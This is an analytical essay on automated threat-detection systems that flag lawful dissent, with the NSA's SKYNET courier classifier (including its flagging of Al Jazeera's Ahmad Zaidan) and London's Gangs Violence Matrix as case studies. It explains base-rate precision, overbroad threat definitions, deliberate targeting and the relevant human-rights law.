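# When Automated Threat Detection Targets Legitimate Dissent

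## What these systems do and the three ways they go wrong

A threat-detection system is software that scores or selects people, posts or images as possible dangers so that people or software can act on them. Border agencies use such systems to pick out travellers for questioning, police forces to list people they expect to be violent, intelligence agencies to choose whose calls to follow, and social media companies to remove terrorist propaganda. A flag is the system's mark that a person or item may be a threat. Some systems flag dissent, which here means lawful protest, criticism, journalism or minority expression that an authority may dislike.

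Such a flag can have three different causes. The software may have made a mistake, the definition of a threat may be so broad that it covers lawful speech, or the operator may have set out to find its critics. The journalist held at the airport usually can't tell which of these happened to her, and each calls for a very different remedy.

### Why operators want them

Operators have real attacks to prevent. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe several recent cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Indian investigators reportedly found that the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a rocket. The United States arrested a senior member of Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi armed group close to Iran, and accused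 him of planning attacks on American Jewish sites. They say the most persistent danger in the United States comes from individuals and small cells who are well connected online but belong to no formal organisation. Such people often give themselves away in what they post. No staff could read everything to find those posts, but software can now transcribe a phone call, translate it and attach a threat score.

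The volume of posts also used to limit what operators could monitor. Keyword lists were easy to run but crude, purpose-built classifiers needed many labelled examples for each language and topic, and a human analyst needs perhaps a minute for each post. A language model needs only a plain-language description of the threat, which it can apply to posts in any major language for a small fraction of a cent each. An agency can now read everyone's posts instead of choosing whom to read, and it can change what it is looking for by editing a paragraph. The CSIS brief, which broadly favours these tools, warns that surveillance built for security could grow into political monitoring.

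### From a definition to a flag

All these systems follow the same basic steps. Someone defines a threat in a statute, a company's rulebook or an instruction to a model. Someone collects data, such as posts, travel records, phone logs and lists of who knows whom. The software then either scores each person or item or looks for a match with something already on file. Platforms, for instance, use matching databases, which store digital fingerprints of banned images or videos, to remove copies automatically. Systems that assign scores also have a threshold, the score above which they flag a person or item. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also more harmless people, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

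Then a person or a machine acts on the flag by searching a suitcase, deleting a video or refusing a visa. Having a human at this step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because officials tend to defer to a computer's output even when little evidence supports it.

The last step is appeal, and it's often missing. *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024), sent to a federal oversight board, describes the US Department of Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System, which applies secret "targeting rules" to judge whether a traveller poses a threat. Its results can lead to long detentions at the border, intrusive searches and unexplained visa denials. Outsiders don't know whether it uses machine learning, but that hardly matters to the traveller. Americans on the No Fly List can get confirmation that they are on it, though the government may withhold its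 reasons. People on other watchlists, or picked out by a risk-prediction system for extra questioning, don't get even that confirmation. This secrecy also harms the operator, because an agency that never hears from the people it wrongly flagged has a poor idea of how many there are.

### Precision, and why rare threats are hard to find

Four quantities describe how well a system performs. The base rate, *b*, is the share of real threats among all the people or items scanned. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of real threats the system fails to flag. The false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of harmless people or items it flags. Precision, the share of flags that are real threats, matters most to anyone who has just received a flag.

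Precision follows from the other three. Write T for "is a real threat" and F for "the system flags it". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives

P(T | F) = P(F | T) × P(T) / P(F)

Flags come from two groups, the real threats that the system catches and the harmless cases that it flags by mistake, so

P(F) = P(F | T) × P(T) + P(F | not T) × P(not T)

Here P(T) is *b*, P(F | T) is 1 − *m*, and P(F | not T) is *a*. Substituting,

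precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*a*]

When threats are rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is almost one, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-alarm rate *a* is also tiny. For at least half the flags to be real threats, *a* can be no higher than *b*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *b*), which is roughly the base rate or less. Few systems that judge human behaviour come close to that.

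Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated what share of alarms would be real for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He assumed a million log entries a day, about twenty of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Letting the detector miss three intrusions in ten only lowered that share to 58%, so the share depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Axelsson expected that if most alarms were false, a security officer would soon learn to ignore them all. When the alarms are about people, a worse possibility is that officers keep acting on them.

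An operator's claim of high overall accuracy means very little, because software that flagged nobody would be right about nearly everyone. Precision also falls when automation makes it practical to read everyone's posts. An agency that reads only the posts of people it already has reason to suspect has a fairly high base rate, *b*. When it uses the same software on a whole population, the error rates stay the same but *b* is far lower.

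The operator may not know *b*. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a related point about the months after September 11. In an interview with Borradori in *Philosophy in a Time of Terror* (2003), he said that a state that cannot measure the dangers it faces may be overreacting and have no way of finding out.

### Error, definition and intent

A classification error is a flag that is wrong by the operator's own definition of a threat. Suppose a police force is looking for people who plan bombings. Its software flags a union organiser who texts a colleague that they are going to blow up Friday's shareholder meeting. She means that they will ask about pensions, and any officer who read the whole exchange would agree that she isn't planning a bombing.

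When the definition of a threat is so broad that it covers lawful dissent, a flag can be correct by that definition and still wrongful. Suppose an interior ministry tells its software to find posts that undermine confidence in the security services, and the software flags a newspaper's account of deaths in police custody. The article probably does undermine that confidence, so the software has applied the definition correctly.

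Deliberate targeting occurs when an operator uses a threat-detection system to find or deter critics. For example, a mayor's office might license face-recognition software to spot violent football supporters. An aide could then load photographs of the residents who spoke against a stadium deal and set an alert for whenever one of them comes near city hall.

Better accuracy fixes only the union organiser's case. Engineers measure accuracy against labelled examples, and the labels follow the system's definition of a threat. A more accurate model will learn what organisers mean by "blowing up a meeting". But the ministry's definition counts the newspaper article as a threat, so a more accurate model would flag more articles like it, and measured precision could reach 100% even if every flag fell on lawful speech. Better accuracy would also make the system more useful to the mayor's aide. Axelsson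 observed that relaxing the requirements for calling something an intrusion catches more intrusions but also misclassifies more innocent activity. Those errors show up as false alarms in his setting, whereas a ministry that relaxes its definition of a threat counts them as correct detections.

Each failure also requires different evidence. Comparing a flag with the definition shows whether it was a classification error. An overbroad definition is evident from its text, if the public can read it. Deliberate targeting is the hardest to prove because it takes records of who asked for what, or a pattern of flags that the stated purpose can't explain. Real cases often combine these failures. A vague definition lets an official act on a grudge while appearing to follow the rules, and an operator may be slow to correct an error that affects its critics.

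### What the law protects

Calling a definition overbroad requires some view of what it should exclude. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states, offers one. Article 19 covers opinion and expression, article 21 covers peaceful assembly, and a committee of independent experts publishes interpretations of both.

The protection of opinion is absolute. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), a state may not impair anyone's rights over their "actual, perceived or supposed opinions", and that wording seems to cover a view that software has merely inferred from someone's friends or reading. The protection of expression is broad but has limits, and it covers political argument, journalism and even deeply offensive speech. A state may restrict expression only through a sufficiently precise law, for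 one of a few listed purposes such as national security or public order, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. It must also show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". It may never punish a journalist solely for criticising the government. Offences such as "glorifying" terrorism or "extremist activity" need clear definitions, for much the same reason that the ministry's instruction did. The Committee adds that people should be able to find out what personal data automatic files hold about them, and for what purpose, and to have errors corrected.

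For protests, the dividing line is violence, which the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* (2020) defines as physical force likely to cause injury, death or serious damage to property. Pushing, shoving and blocking traffic don't count, and non-violent civil disobedience can still be protected. Wearing a helmet or a gas mask is not enough to make someone violent. Isolated violence by some marchers does not count against the others, which is a problem for software that scores people by their associates. To treat particular participants as violent, authorities need credible evidence that those people are inciting violence that is likely to follow, that they intend violence and plan to act on it, or that violence on their part is imminent. Planning, travelling to and publicising a march are also protected. The committee accepts that surveillance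 can protect the public by detecting threats. Surveillance can also have a chilling effect, in which people stay silent or avoid protests because they fear being flagged. This can happen even if the system never makes a mistake.

American law allows a state to punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when it is incitement, meaning that the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. The Supreme Court set this test in Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally of possible "revengeance" against the government. Four years later, in Hess v. Indiana, the Court applied the test to an antiwar demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, and found at most a call for illegal action at some indefinite time. This protection does not cover genuine threats against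 particular people or helping to plan an attack.

The two bodies of law conflict in places. Article 20 of the Covenant obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, while Brandenburg protects much of this speech. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation on that article. Private platforms complicate matters further because the First Amendment restrains only government.

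Speech that approves of violence without organising any remains hard to judge. Someone may praise an armed group that claims to fight for her people, a speaker may call for an uprising without naming a date, or a reporter may repost a militant video to show what is in it. Judging these cases depends on intent, likelihood and timing, which in turn depend on the speaker, the audience and the occasion. A system that has only the text of a post lacks most of that information.

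### The comparison with autoimmune disease

A security system that flags the public it serves resembles an autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Computer scientists arrived at this comparison in the 1990s, while building defences modelled on the immune system. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) treated computer security as the problem of telling "self" from "other". The body makes immune cells called T cells with random receptors, and an organ called the thymus destroys those that bind to the body's own proteins. Their program worked the same way. It cut the protected data into short strings, generated random strings, threw away any that matched the data and kept the rest as detectors. If a detector later matched something in the data, the data had changed.

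The method needs data that are clean at the start and fairly stable afterwards. Stability is hard to achieve even on a computer. In *Computer Immunology*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997) recorded the normal behaviour of a printing program in live use, and their catalogue of normal patterns roughly doubled between the first month and the fourth, from 171 to 354. A country's politics are much less stable, and new movements look abnormal because they are new. Forrest and colleagues described autoimmune disease as the immune system confusing self with other. They preferred misses to false alarms, since another layer of defence might catch what the first missed. Counterterrorism agencies are held responsible for every attack they miss, so they have strong reasons to prefer false alarms.

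The French philosopher Jacques Derrida applied the term "auto-immunity" to politics. Haddad (2004), in *Derrida and Democracy at Risk*, follows the term from Derrida's 1996 essay on religion to his writing after September 11, where it means that something destroys a part of itself so that the rest can survive. Derrida's examples include Algeria, where the authorities halted elections in 1992 for fear that Islamists would win and end democracy, and the United States, which cut back liberties in the name of defending them. Haddad notices that Derrida wavers between two meanings, an attack on any part of oneself and an attack on one's own defences. The second is more specific and fits the flagging of journalists fairly well, because reporting and protest are among the ways people in a democracy find out that officials are abusing their power. But Haddad also sees a danger in it. If elections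 and freedoms count as parts of an immune system, democracy seems to be organised entirely around its own defence, though one might have thought they were what it was defending. A march is also lawful whether or not it serves any defensive purpose.

The analogy has other limits. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that an immune system does not deal with privacy or secrets. A more serious difference for politics is that an immune system has no interests apart from the body's. It gains nothing by attacking a joint, and it suffers with the rest of the body. A government or a police force consists of people with budgets, careers and elections to think about, and some of them benefit when a critic goes quiet. The result can be entrenchment, in which those who hold power become harder to criticise, compete with or remove. Institutions, unlike bodies, also decide who belongs to the "self", and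 an official who describes the opposition as an infection has already decided that it does not belong.

The comparison with autoimmune disease fits classification errors. It fits overbroad definitions less well, because somebody chose the words, and it doesn't fit deliberate targeting at all. Doctors often treat autoimmune disease by suppressing the immune response, and the equivalent here would be a higher threshold for flagging people. That would spare the union organiser but wouldn't help the residents who opposed the stadium, because the aide loaded their photographs by hand.

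## SKYNET: a journalist flagged as an al-Qaeda courier

In June 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave a presentation on software called SKYNET. They hoped it would identify couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders by their travel and phone use. They thought one high-scoring phone probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them in May 2015.

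The NSA had good reason to look for couriers, since the CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one through his calling patterns. The NSA's slides, *SKYNET* (2012), include error rates, so readers can estimate roughly how reliable a flag was.

### From phone records to a score

SKYNET used metadata, which show when a phone makes or receives calls and roughly where it is, but not what anyone says. The analysts started with about 55 million phone numbers or SIM card identities ("selectors") that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They described each one by 80 features of its owner's travel and calling. For instance, they counted how many cell sites a phone had used, because the known couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis.

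Intelligence agencies often start from a suspect's phone and follow his calls to his contacts, then to theirs. The SKYNET analysts deliberately avoided this method because they wanted to find strangers who behaved like couriers, even if they had never called one.

Their examples of couriers were seven phone identities, each a number paired with a SIM card. To test a detector, they trained it on six of the seven and checked how the seventh scored against phones drawn at random, leaving out each of the seven in turn. They assumed that the random phones all belonged to harmless people, which is safe enough when couriers are so rare.

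The first detector treated each phone as a point in an 80-dimensional space, with one dimension for each feature. It averaged the known couriers' points to find their centroid, then gave higher scores to phones closer to it. This worked badly, perhaps because averaging doesn't identify which features matter, and because couriers who live differently may not resemble their average.

The second detector was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone, such as whether it used more than ten cell sites in a week. The software picks the questions that best separate the couriers from everyone else. It builds each tree from a different random sample of phones and features so that the trees don't all make the same mistakes. A phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's. Unlike the centroid, a forest can ignore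 useless features and detect combinations, such as a lot of travel with very few outgoing calls.

To find more training examples, the analysts then searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they found, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns.

| Detector | False-alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Already under surveillance, of the top 500 |
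|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 (expected) |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given |
| Centroid, outgoing calls only | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports added | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 |

### What a test on seven couriers can show

A 50% miss rate means the analysts set the threshold so that half of the hidden couriers would score above it. The test was coarse because there were only seven couriers, a number that can't be split exactly in half. If a detector finds four of seven couriers, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 18% to 90%.

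The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, although the analysts measured it on 100,000 phones. A rate of 0.008% means they flagged only eight of those phones, using a threshold that depended on the middle courier's score. According to the slides, the analysts also used 100,000 random phones to train the forest to recognize ordinary Pakistanis. If those were the same phones, the forest had already been trained to treat them as harmless, and the true false-alarm rate would be higher. There would be a similar problem if two of the seven identities belonged to one man who had changed his SIM card, because hiding one would leave the other in the training data.

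Mean reciprocal rank has the same weakness. The analysts divided one by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, then averaged the results. Two couriers in second and fifth place would be enough to give an average of at least 1/10, wherever the other five ranked. This measure got slightly worse when the analysts added the numbers from reports, even though the false-alarm rate fell by a factor of more than twenty.

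The choice of comparison group also matters, because couriers are easier to tell apart from people who live very differently. In earlier experiments, the analysts could find a threshold at which the miss rate and the false-alarm rate were both between 10% and 20%. The centroid did much worse once they compared couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies.

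### How many flags would have been right

Nobody outside al-Qaeda knew how many couriers there were. Suppose there were 100. At the better setting, SKYNET would flag 50 of them. It would also flag 0.008% of everyone else, which is about 4,400 harmless people. The precision formula from the previous section then gives

precision = 50 / (50 + 4,400) ≈ 1.1%

so 88 of every 89 flags would be wrong. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.18%, the software would flag about 99,000 harmless people, and precision would be

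precision = 50 / (50 + 99,000) ≈ 0.05%

or one courier in roughly 2,000 flags. A larger number of couriers helps less than one might hope: with 1,000 of them, precision at the better setting would still be only about 10%. For half the flags to be right with 100 couriers, the false-alarm rate would have to be below one in a million.

An NSA analyst could fairly reply that nobody intended to act on all 4,400. A phone picked at random has a 1 in 550,000 chance of belonging to one of the 100 couriers, while a flagged phone has a 1 in 89 chance, about six thousand times higher. The analyst can also start with the highest scores, where precision is probably better. Flagging is a good way to decide which phones to look at next, but a flag is very weak evidence that any particular person works for al-Qaeda.

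### Agreement with earlier suspicion

The analysts could not find out who all the high scorers really were, so they counted how many were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance by the agency. Of the top 500, 21 were tasked, while a random 500 would have included 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

A result 33 times better than chance shows that the forest had learned something. But tasking records whom the agency already suspected, so a detector that reproduced the agency's mistakes would score as well on this test as one that found real couriers. Tasking also covers far more than couriers. If 0.64 of every 500 phones were tasked, the agency was watching roughly 70,000 Pakistani numbers. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence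 service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The test gives no information about the other 479 phones.

The phone numbers added to the training data make this more circular, because they came from the agency's own reports, and an agency is more likely to be watching a number it has written a report about. A random forest also tends to give high scores to the phones it was trained on. If the analysts left those phones in the ranking, which the slides don't rule out, they account for some of the rise from 5 tasked phones to 21.

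### Why a reporter moves like a courier

The slide about Zaidan shows his photograph and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. His phone scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, but not necessarily highest in Pakistan. The analysts wrote "PROB" before his name, apparently because they weren't certain the phone was his.

The Intercept also published a second set of SKYNET slides, which lists some of the behaviour that interested the agency, such as trips from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back within a month, overnight stays, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that only receive calls. A reporter who covers militants may do most of these things. He travels to meet sources, stays the night, and perhaps changes his SIM card to protect them. Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several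 times and received his taped messages for broadcast. He recalled that in 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette. At a meeting like that, the reporter and the courier are in the same place at the same time, and metadata can't show that the reporter is there for a story.

This makes the average false-alarm rate misleading for someone like Zaidan. The 0.008% figure is for Pakistanis drawn at random, most of whom travel much less than a courier. Reporters, aid workers and long-distance traders are such a small part of the population that the software could flag a large share of them without raising the average much.

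Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Muslim Brotherhood. He called it absurd to infer a journalist's loyalties from his contacts, call logs or sources. Letters from bin Laden's compound support his denial about al-Qaeda. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary, but to offer any other suggestions only indirectly, a precaution he would hardly have needed with one of his own members. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, Zaidan pointed out that Western reporters had met bin Laden without attracting the same suspicion. He also feared that someone might now kill him and let the United States take the blame.

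If Zaidan was not a courier, his high score was a classification error. But the analysts had written his employer on the slide, which offered an innocent explanation for the score, and they still presented him as an example of what the software could find. Al Jazeera suspected deliberate targeting, with some reason, because the United States had bombed its Kabul office in 2001 and held one of its cameramen at Guantánamo for six years without charge. However, targeting a well-known bureau chief would not have required a search of 55 million phones.

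It is also possible that the agency knew he was a reporter and wanted to follow him to the people he interviewed. In May 2010, bin Laden warned of this risk, saying that someone might hide a tracking chip in a journalist's belongings, especially Zaidan's. If the agency was using him this way, the software had produced a useful lead, and the harm would be to journalism, because sources would have good reason to avoid him.

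### The watch list and the drone strikes

SKYNET probably didn't put Zaidan on a watch list. The slide shows his number in the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment, a US database of more than a million names, which suggests that the government had an older file on him. The analysts gave no evidence for calling him a member of al-Qaeda, and the NSA declined to explain the label to The Intercept. His high score would mean very little if his phone was among those that the analysts had taken from reports about couriers, and it is unclear whether it was.

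In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup argued in the technology magazine Ars Technica that many of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by American drone strikes since 2004 may have been innocent people whom SKYNET had picked out. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises their article. They quoted Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, calling the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic".

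Ball's criticism of the methods was reasonable, given how little the test could show, but the claim about deaths is much weaker. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that same month and questioned whether anyone had used SKYNET's results to choose targets. The claim also counts deaths starting eight years before the analysts presented what they called preliminary results. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he wasn't describing this classifier.

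Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* offers a more plausible account, in which analysts and commanders use metadata analysis as one of several sources. A weak flag can still cause harm by adding to the doubts in other intelligence, and with so many people involved, it becomes difficult to say who made the mistake. Under the laws of war, belonging to a suspect network is also not enough to make someone a lawful target, and a classifier like SKYNET at best finds people who seem to belong to one.

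### The lawsuit

In March 2017 Zaidan sued the US government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported from rebel-held Syria. Both believed they were on a "kill list" of people whom the United States had approved for lethal strikes. As evidence, Zaidan cited the SKYNET slides and Kareem cited five explosions that had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016, one from a drone-launched Hellfire missile.

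A federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claims in June 2018, and he did not appeal. The judge ruled that he lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown an injury that a court could address. Zaidan had shown no connection between a high SKYNET score and the kill list, and could not name anyone from the SKYNET list whom the United States had tried to kill.

The judge let part of Kareem's case continue, and the government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In September 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, on that ground. The judge opened her opinion by acknowledging that there may be no constitutional right more essential than due process before the government takes a life.

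Kareem appealed and lost for a different reason. Judge Henderson (2021), in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, wrote for the appeals court that Kareem lacked standing too. Many armed forces were fighting around Idlib and Aleppo that summer, and he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or that anyone had aimed them at him. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in November 2021 without giving a reason, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit*. No court decided whether either man was on a list. The government held the evidence that would have settled the question, and such secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check these systems.

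### After 2025

In August 2025 Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, whom he had interviewed when al-Sharaa led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. He still held the post a year later, when Eyon (2026), in *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency's relaunch*, reported on his visit to the state news agency. Soon after his appointment he called on the Syrian Muslim Brotherhood to dissolve itself. Jordan Daily reported that analysts had regarded him as a former Brotherhood figure, which leaves some doubt about his denial of the Brotherhood label. It doesn't support the al-Qaeda label, because the Brotherhood is a different organisation. Nor is a political job in 2025 evidence that he carried messages for al-Qaeda in 2012.

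Kareem became a critic of the same government, objecting to its growing ties with the United States and its decision to join the American-led coalition against the Islamic State. Syrian security forces arrested him on 22 December 2025, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Bilal Abdul Kareem*, which does not connect Zaidan with the arrest. *Suits, caves and silence*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Middle East Monitor, indicates that Kareem was still in prison.

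## London's Gangs Matrix: music and friendships as signs of violence

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) kept a list of suspected gang members, the Gangs Violence Matrix, from 2012 to 2024. Officers chose the names and software then scored them, whereas the NSA had used software to search a whole population for couriers. Most of the people the officers chose were young Black men, and the evidence against some of them included appearing in a rap video or being friends online with a suspect. The police were treating minority expression as a sign of violence, though hardly any of it was protest.

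London had a serious problem with gang violence, and nobody disputes that teenagers were killing each other. According to the Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018), 57% of gang-related stabbings caused a serious or fatal injury, compared with 34% of other stabbings. The mayor's policing office, MOPAC, later reported that in 2021 police linked gangs to 81% of the shootings in which someone was hit. These figures depend on what officers count as gang-related.

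### How the list worked

The Metropolitan Police defined a gang as a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who see themselves as a group, are seen that way by others, and engage in "a range of criminal activity and violence". To add someone to the matrix, officers needed intelligence that the person belonged to a gang, corroborated by more than one source. A source could be the police, a partner agency such as a council, or someone in the community. Police in each of the 32 boroughs kept their own list, and the Met combined them.

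A formula then gave each person a score. *The Matrix Reloaded* (Arditti and Bryant, 2018), a defence of the list by a Met employee and a policing professor, explains that the formula added up weighted points for arrests, convictions and intelligence about violence or weapons. A suspected homicide carried one of the highest weights. People who had been attacked could also get a victim score. Because the formula used a rolling window of recent data, someone could drop from the top band to the bottom overnight when an old incident fell outside it.

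Each person's total score put them in a red, amber or green band. In October 2017, when the list held 3,783 people, about 5% were red, 31% amber and 64% green. A person could stay on the list for years with a score of zero, because the formula measured recent violence, while officers decided who was in a gang.

The Met shared the list with councils, housing associations, schools, job centres and the Home Office, which runs immigration. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, investigated and ordered changes in November 2018. It found that the Met often shared everyone's details without separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, according to Local Government Lawyer. The list also did not clearly distinguish victims from offenders, so a housing officer might not know which a tenant was.

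Being on the list could lead to "denial of services", according to the ICO's *Information Commissioner's investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service's Gangs Matrix* (2018). Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) describes a family who received a letter threatening eviction unless their son left his gang, more than a year after he had died. In 2017 someone at Newham council emailed an unredacted list of 203 people to 44 recipients, and rival gang members later got photographs of it through Snapchat. Some of the people named were victims of violence that year, though the ICO could not establish whether the leak was the cause.

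### Videos and friends as evidence

Drill is a style of rap that spread from Chicago to south London in the early 2010s. Its lyrics are often violent, and rappers name their own groups, mock rivals and sometimes refer to real attacks. Police therefore had some reason to watch drill videos. Amnesty reported that officers looked for gang names and hand signs on YouTube, treated online contacts as signs of gang membership, and in some cases used false profiles to befriend young people.

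Such evidence is weak because gang members share estates, schools and musical tastes with many people who aren't in gangs. Suppose that three of the thirty boys on an estate belong to a violent gang, and that all three appear in a video with nine friends from the estate. Appearing in the video raises a boy's chance of being a member from 10% to 25%, but nine of the twelve boys in it aren't members. Requiring a second source helps only if that source has independent evidence, which isn't the case when a youth worker and a police officer are both relying on the same video.

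Under the written rules, friendship with a gang member was not enough for inclusion, so many of these flags were probably classification errors. But the written definition gave officers little help in deciding who belonged to a group with no membership roll. The ICO told the Met to explain what made someone a gang member and to write guidance on using social media as "verifiable intelligence". Arditti and Bryant wanted to keep the list but agreed with Amnesty's criticism of the Met's definition of a gang.

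The police also tried to get drill videos taken down, arguing that some provoked retaliation. Over about two years to May 2018, they asked YouTube to remove between 50 and 60 videos, and it removed roughly 30. In January 2022 they asked Meta, which owns Instagram, to review posts containing "Secrets Not Safe", a track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Meta's staff decided that the track's reference to a 2017 shooting was a veiled threat. They removed posts from 52 accounts, including the rapper's own, and Meta's automated systems then removed copies 112 times.

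Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation decisions. In November 2022 the Board ruled that Meta should restore the clip. It found insufficient evidence of a credible threat and thought Meta had relied too much on the police's interpretation of the lyrics. A threat in a song can be real, but the Board wanted evidence beyond the song itself. It also objected that users could not appeal to the Board when Meta's internal specialists had made the decision, as they had in this case.

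The Board also obtained figures for other requests. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the Met made 286 requests to social media and streaming companies about music, all of it drill, and 255 led to removals. Meta received 21 of those requests and removed content in 14 cases. The police were policing one genre, made mostly by young Black men, through private requests that no court reviewed, though they could fairly say that they had chosen drill because of its links to particular feuds.

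### Ethnicity, zero scores and victims

Amnesty found that 78% of the people on the list in October 2017 were Black, compared with 27% of those the police held responsible for serious youth violence. About 40% had a score of zero, meaning police had no charge or intelligence linking them to violence in the previous two years. The mayor's office examined more than 7,000 people who had been on the list at some point and found similar results, with 80% Black and 38% scoring zero at any given time.

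Arditti and Bryant replied that the zero score was meant to identify gang members who hadn't yet been drawn into the gang's violence. That is a reasonable aim if the police want to offer them help, but sending their names to landlords is much harder to justify. Arditti and Bryant also argued that missing a dangerous person can do at least as much harm as listing a harmless one, and that some white offenders may have been on separate databases of organised crime groups.

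How much ethnicity appears to have affected inclusion depends on the comparison. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) found that Black people made up 22% of Londoners under 25 and 76% of people that age on the list. But they also made up 69% of under-25s facing proceedings for personal robbery, the closest match among the broader offending groups. The remaining gap of seven percentage points is far smaller than the one Amnesty reported.

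MOPAC also built a statistical model of who got onto the list. Having been a robbery suspect made inclusion 4.8 times more likely, and offending in groups made it 4.2 times more likely. Being Black made it 1.9 times more likely, even after controlling for these and other factors. That last figure could overstate the officers' bias, because the model explained only about 30% of the variation and part of the remaining difference could reflect real gang membership that it didn't measure. It could also understate the bias, because who becomes a suspect depends partly on whom the police watch, so controlling for past suspicion can hide bias that came in earlier.

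According to Amnesty, about three-quarters of the people on the list had been victims of violence. But in MOPAC's model, victims of the most serious violence were 5.7 times less likely to be on it. These findings can both be true because, although many gang members get attacked, most victims of violence in London have nothing to do with a gang.

The Met's main defence was that the list worked. People's convictions, cautions and warnings rose before police added them to the list, fell sharply afterwards and kept falling, more slowly, after they were removed. MOPAC's 2018 reviewers accepted this as a benefit. But officers tend to add people when their offending is at its worst, and it usually falls from that point whatever the police do. Prison also explains some of the fall, since about a third of the people on the list were in custody. A convincing test would compare people on the list with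 similar people whom the police had left off.

### The settlement and the replacement

The Met removed 374 people in response to the ICO's order, and the ICO then said it was satisfied, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*. By the end of 2021 the list had roughly halved from its 2017 peak, but its composition had hardly changed. Of the people on it, 80% were still Black and 65% were still rated green.

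Awate Suleiman, a musician and writer, spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether he was on the Matrix. He had to sue, together with UNJUST UK, a group that campaigns against discrimination in policing, before the Met told him that he was not. Liberty, the human rights organisation that represented them, reports in *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) that his anxiety had at times kept him from leaving his house, a chilling effect on someone the system had never flagged.

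The two sides settled in November 2022, a week before the hearing. Liberty reported that the Met had admitted operating the list unlawfully and breaching the right to private and family life. The Met did not mention that admission in its announcement, *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022), but said it had removed more than 1,100 low-risk people, 65% of the list. It had defended including them for years, and it removed them without having to give up the matrix.

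The Met ended the list on 13 February 2024. It said it would keep the data for one more year to answer requests and then destroy it, so anyone who did not ask in that time would no longer be able to find out whether they had been on the list.

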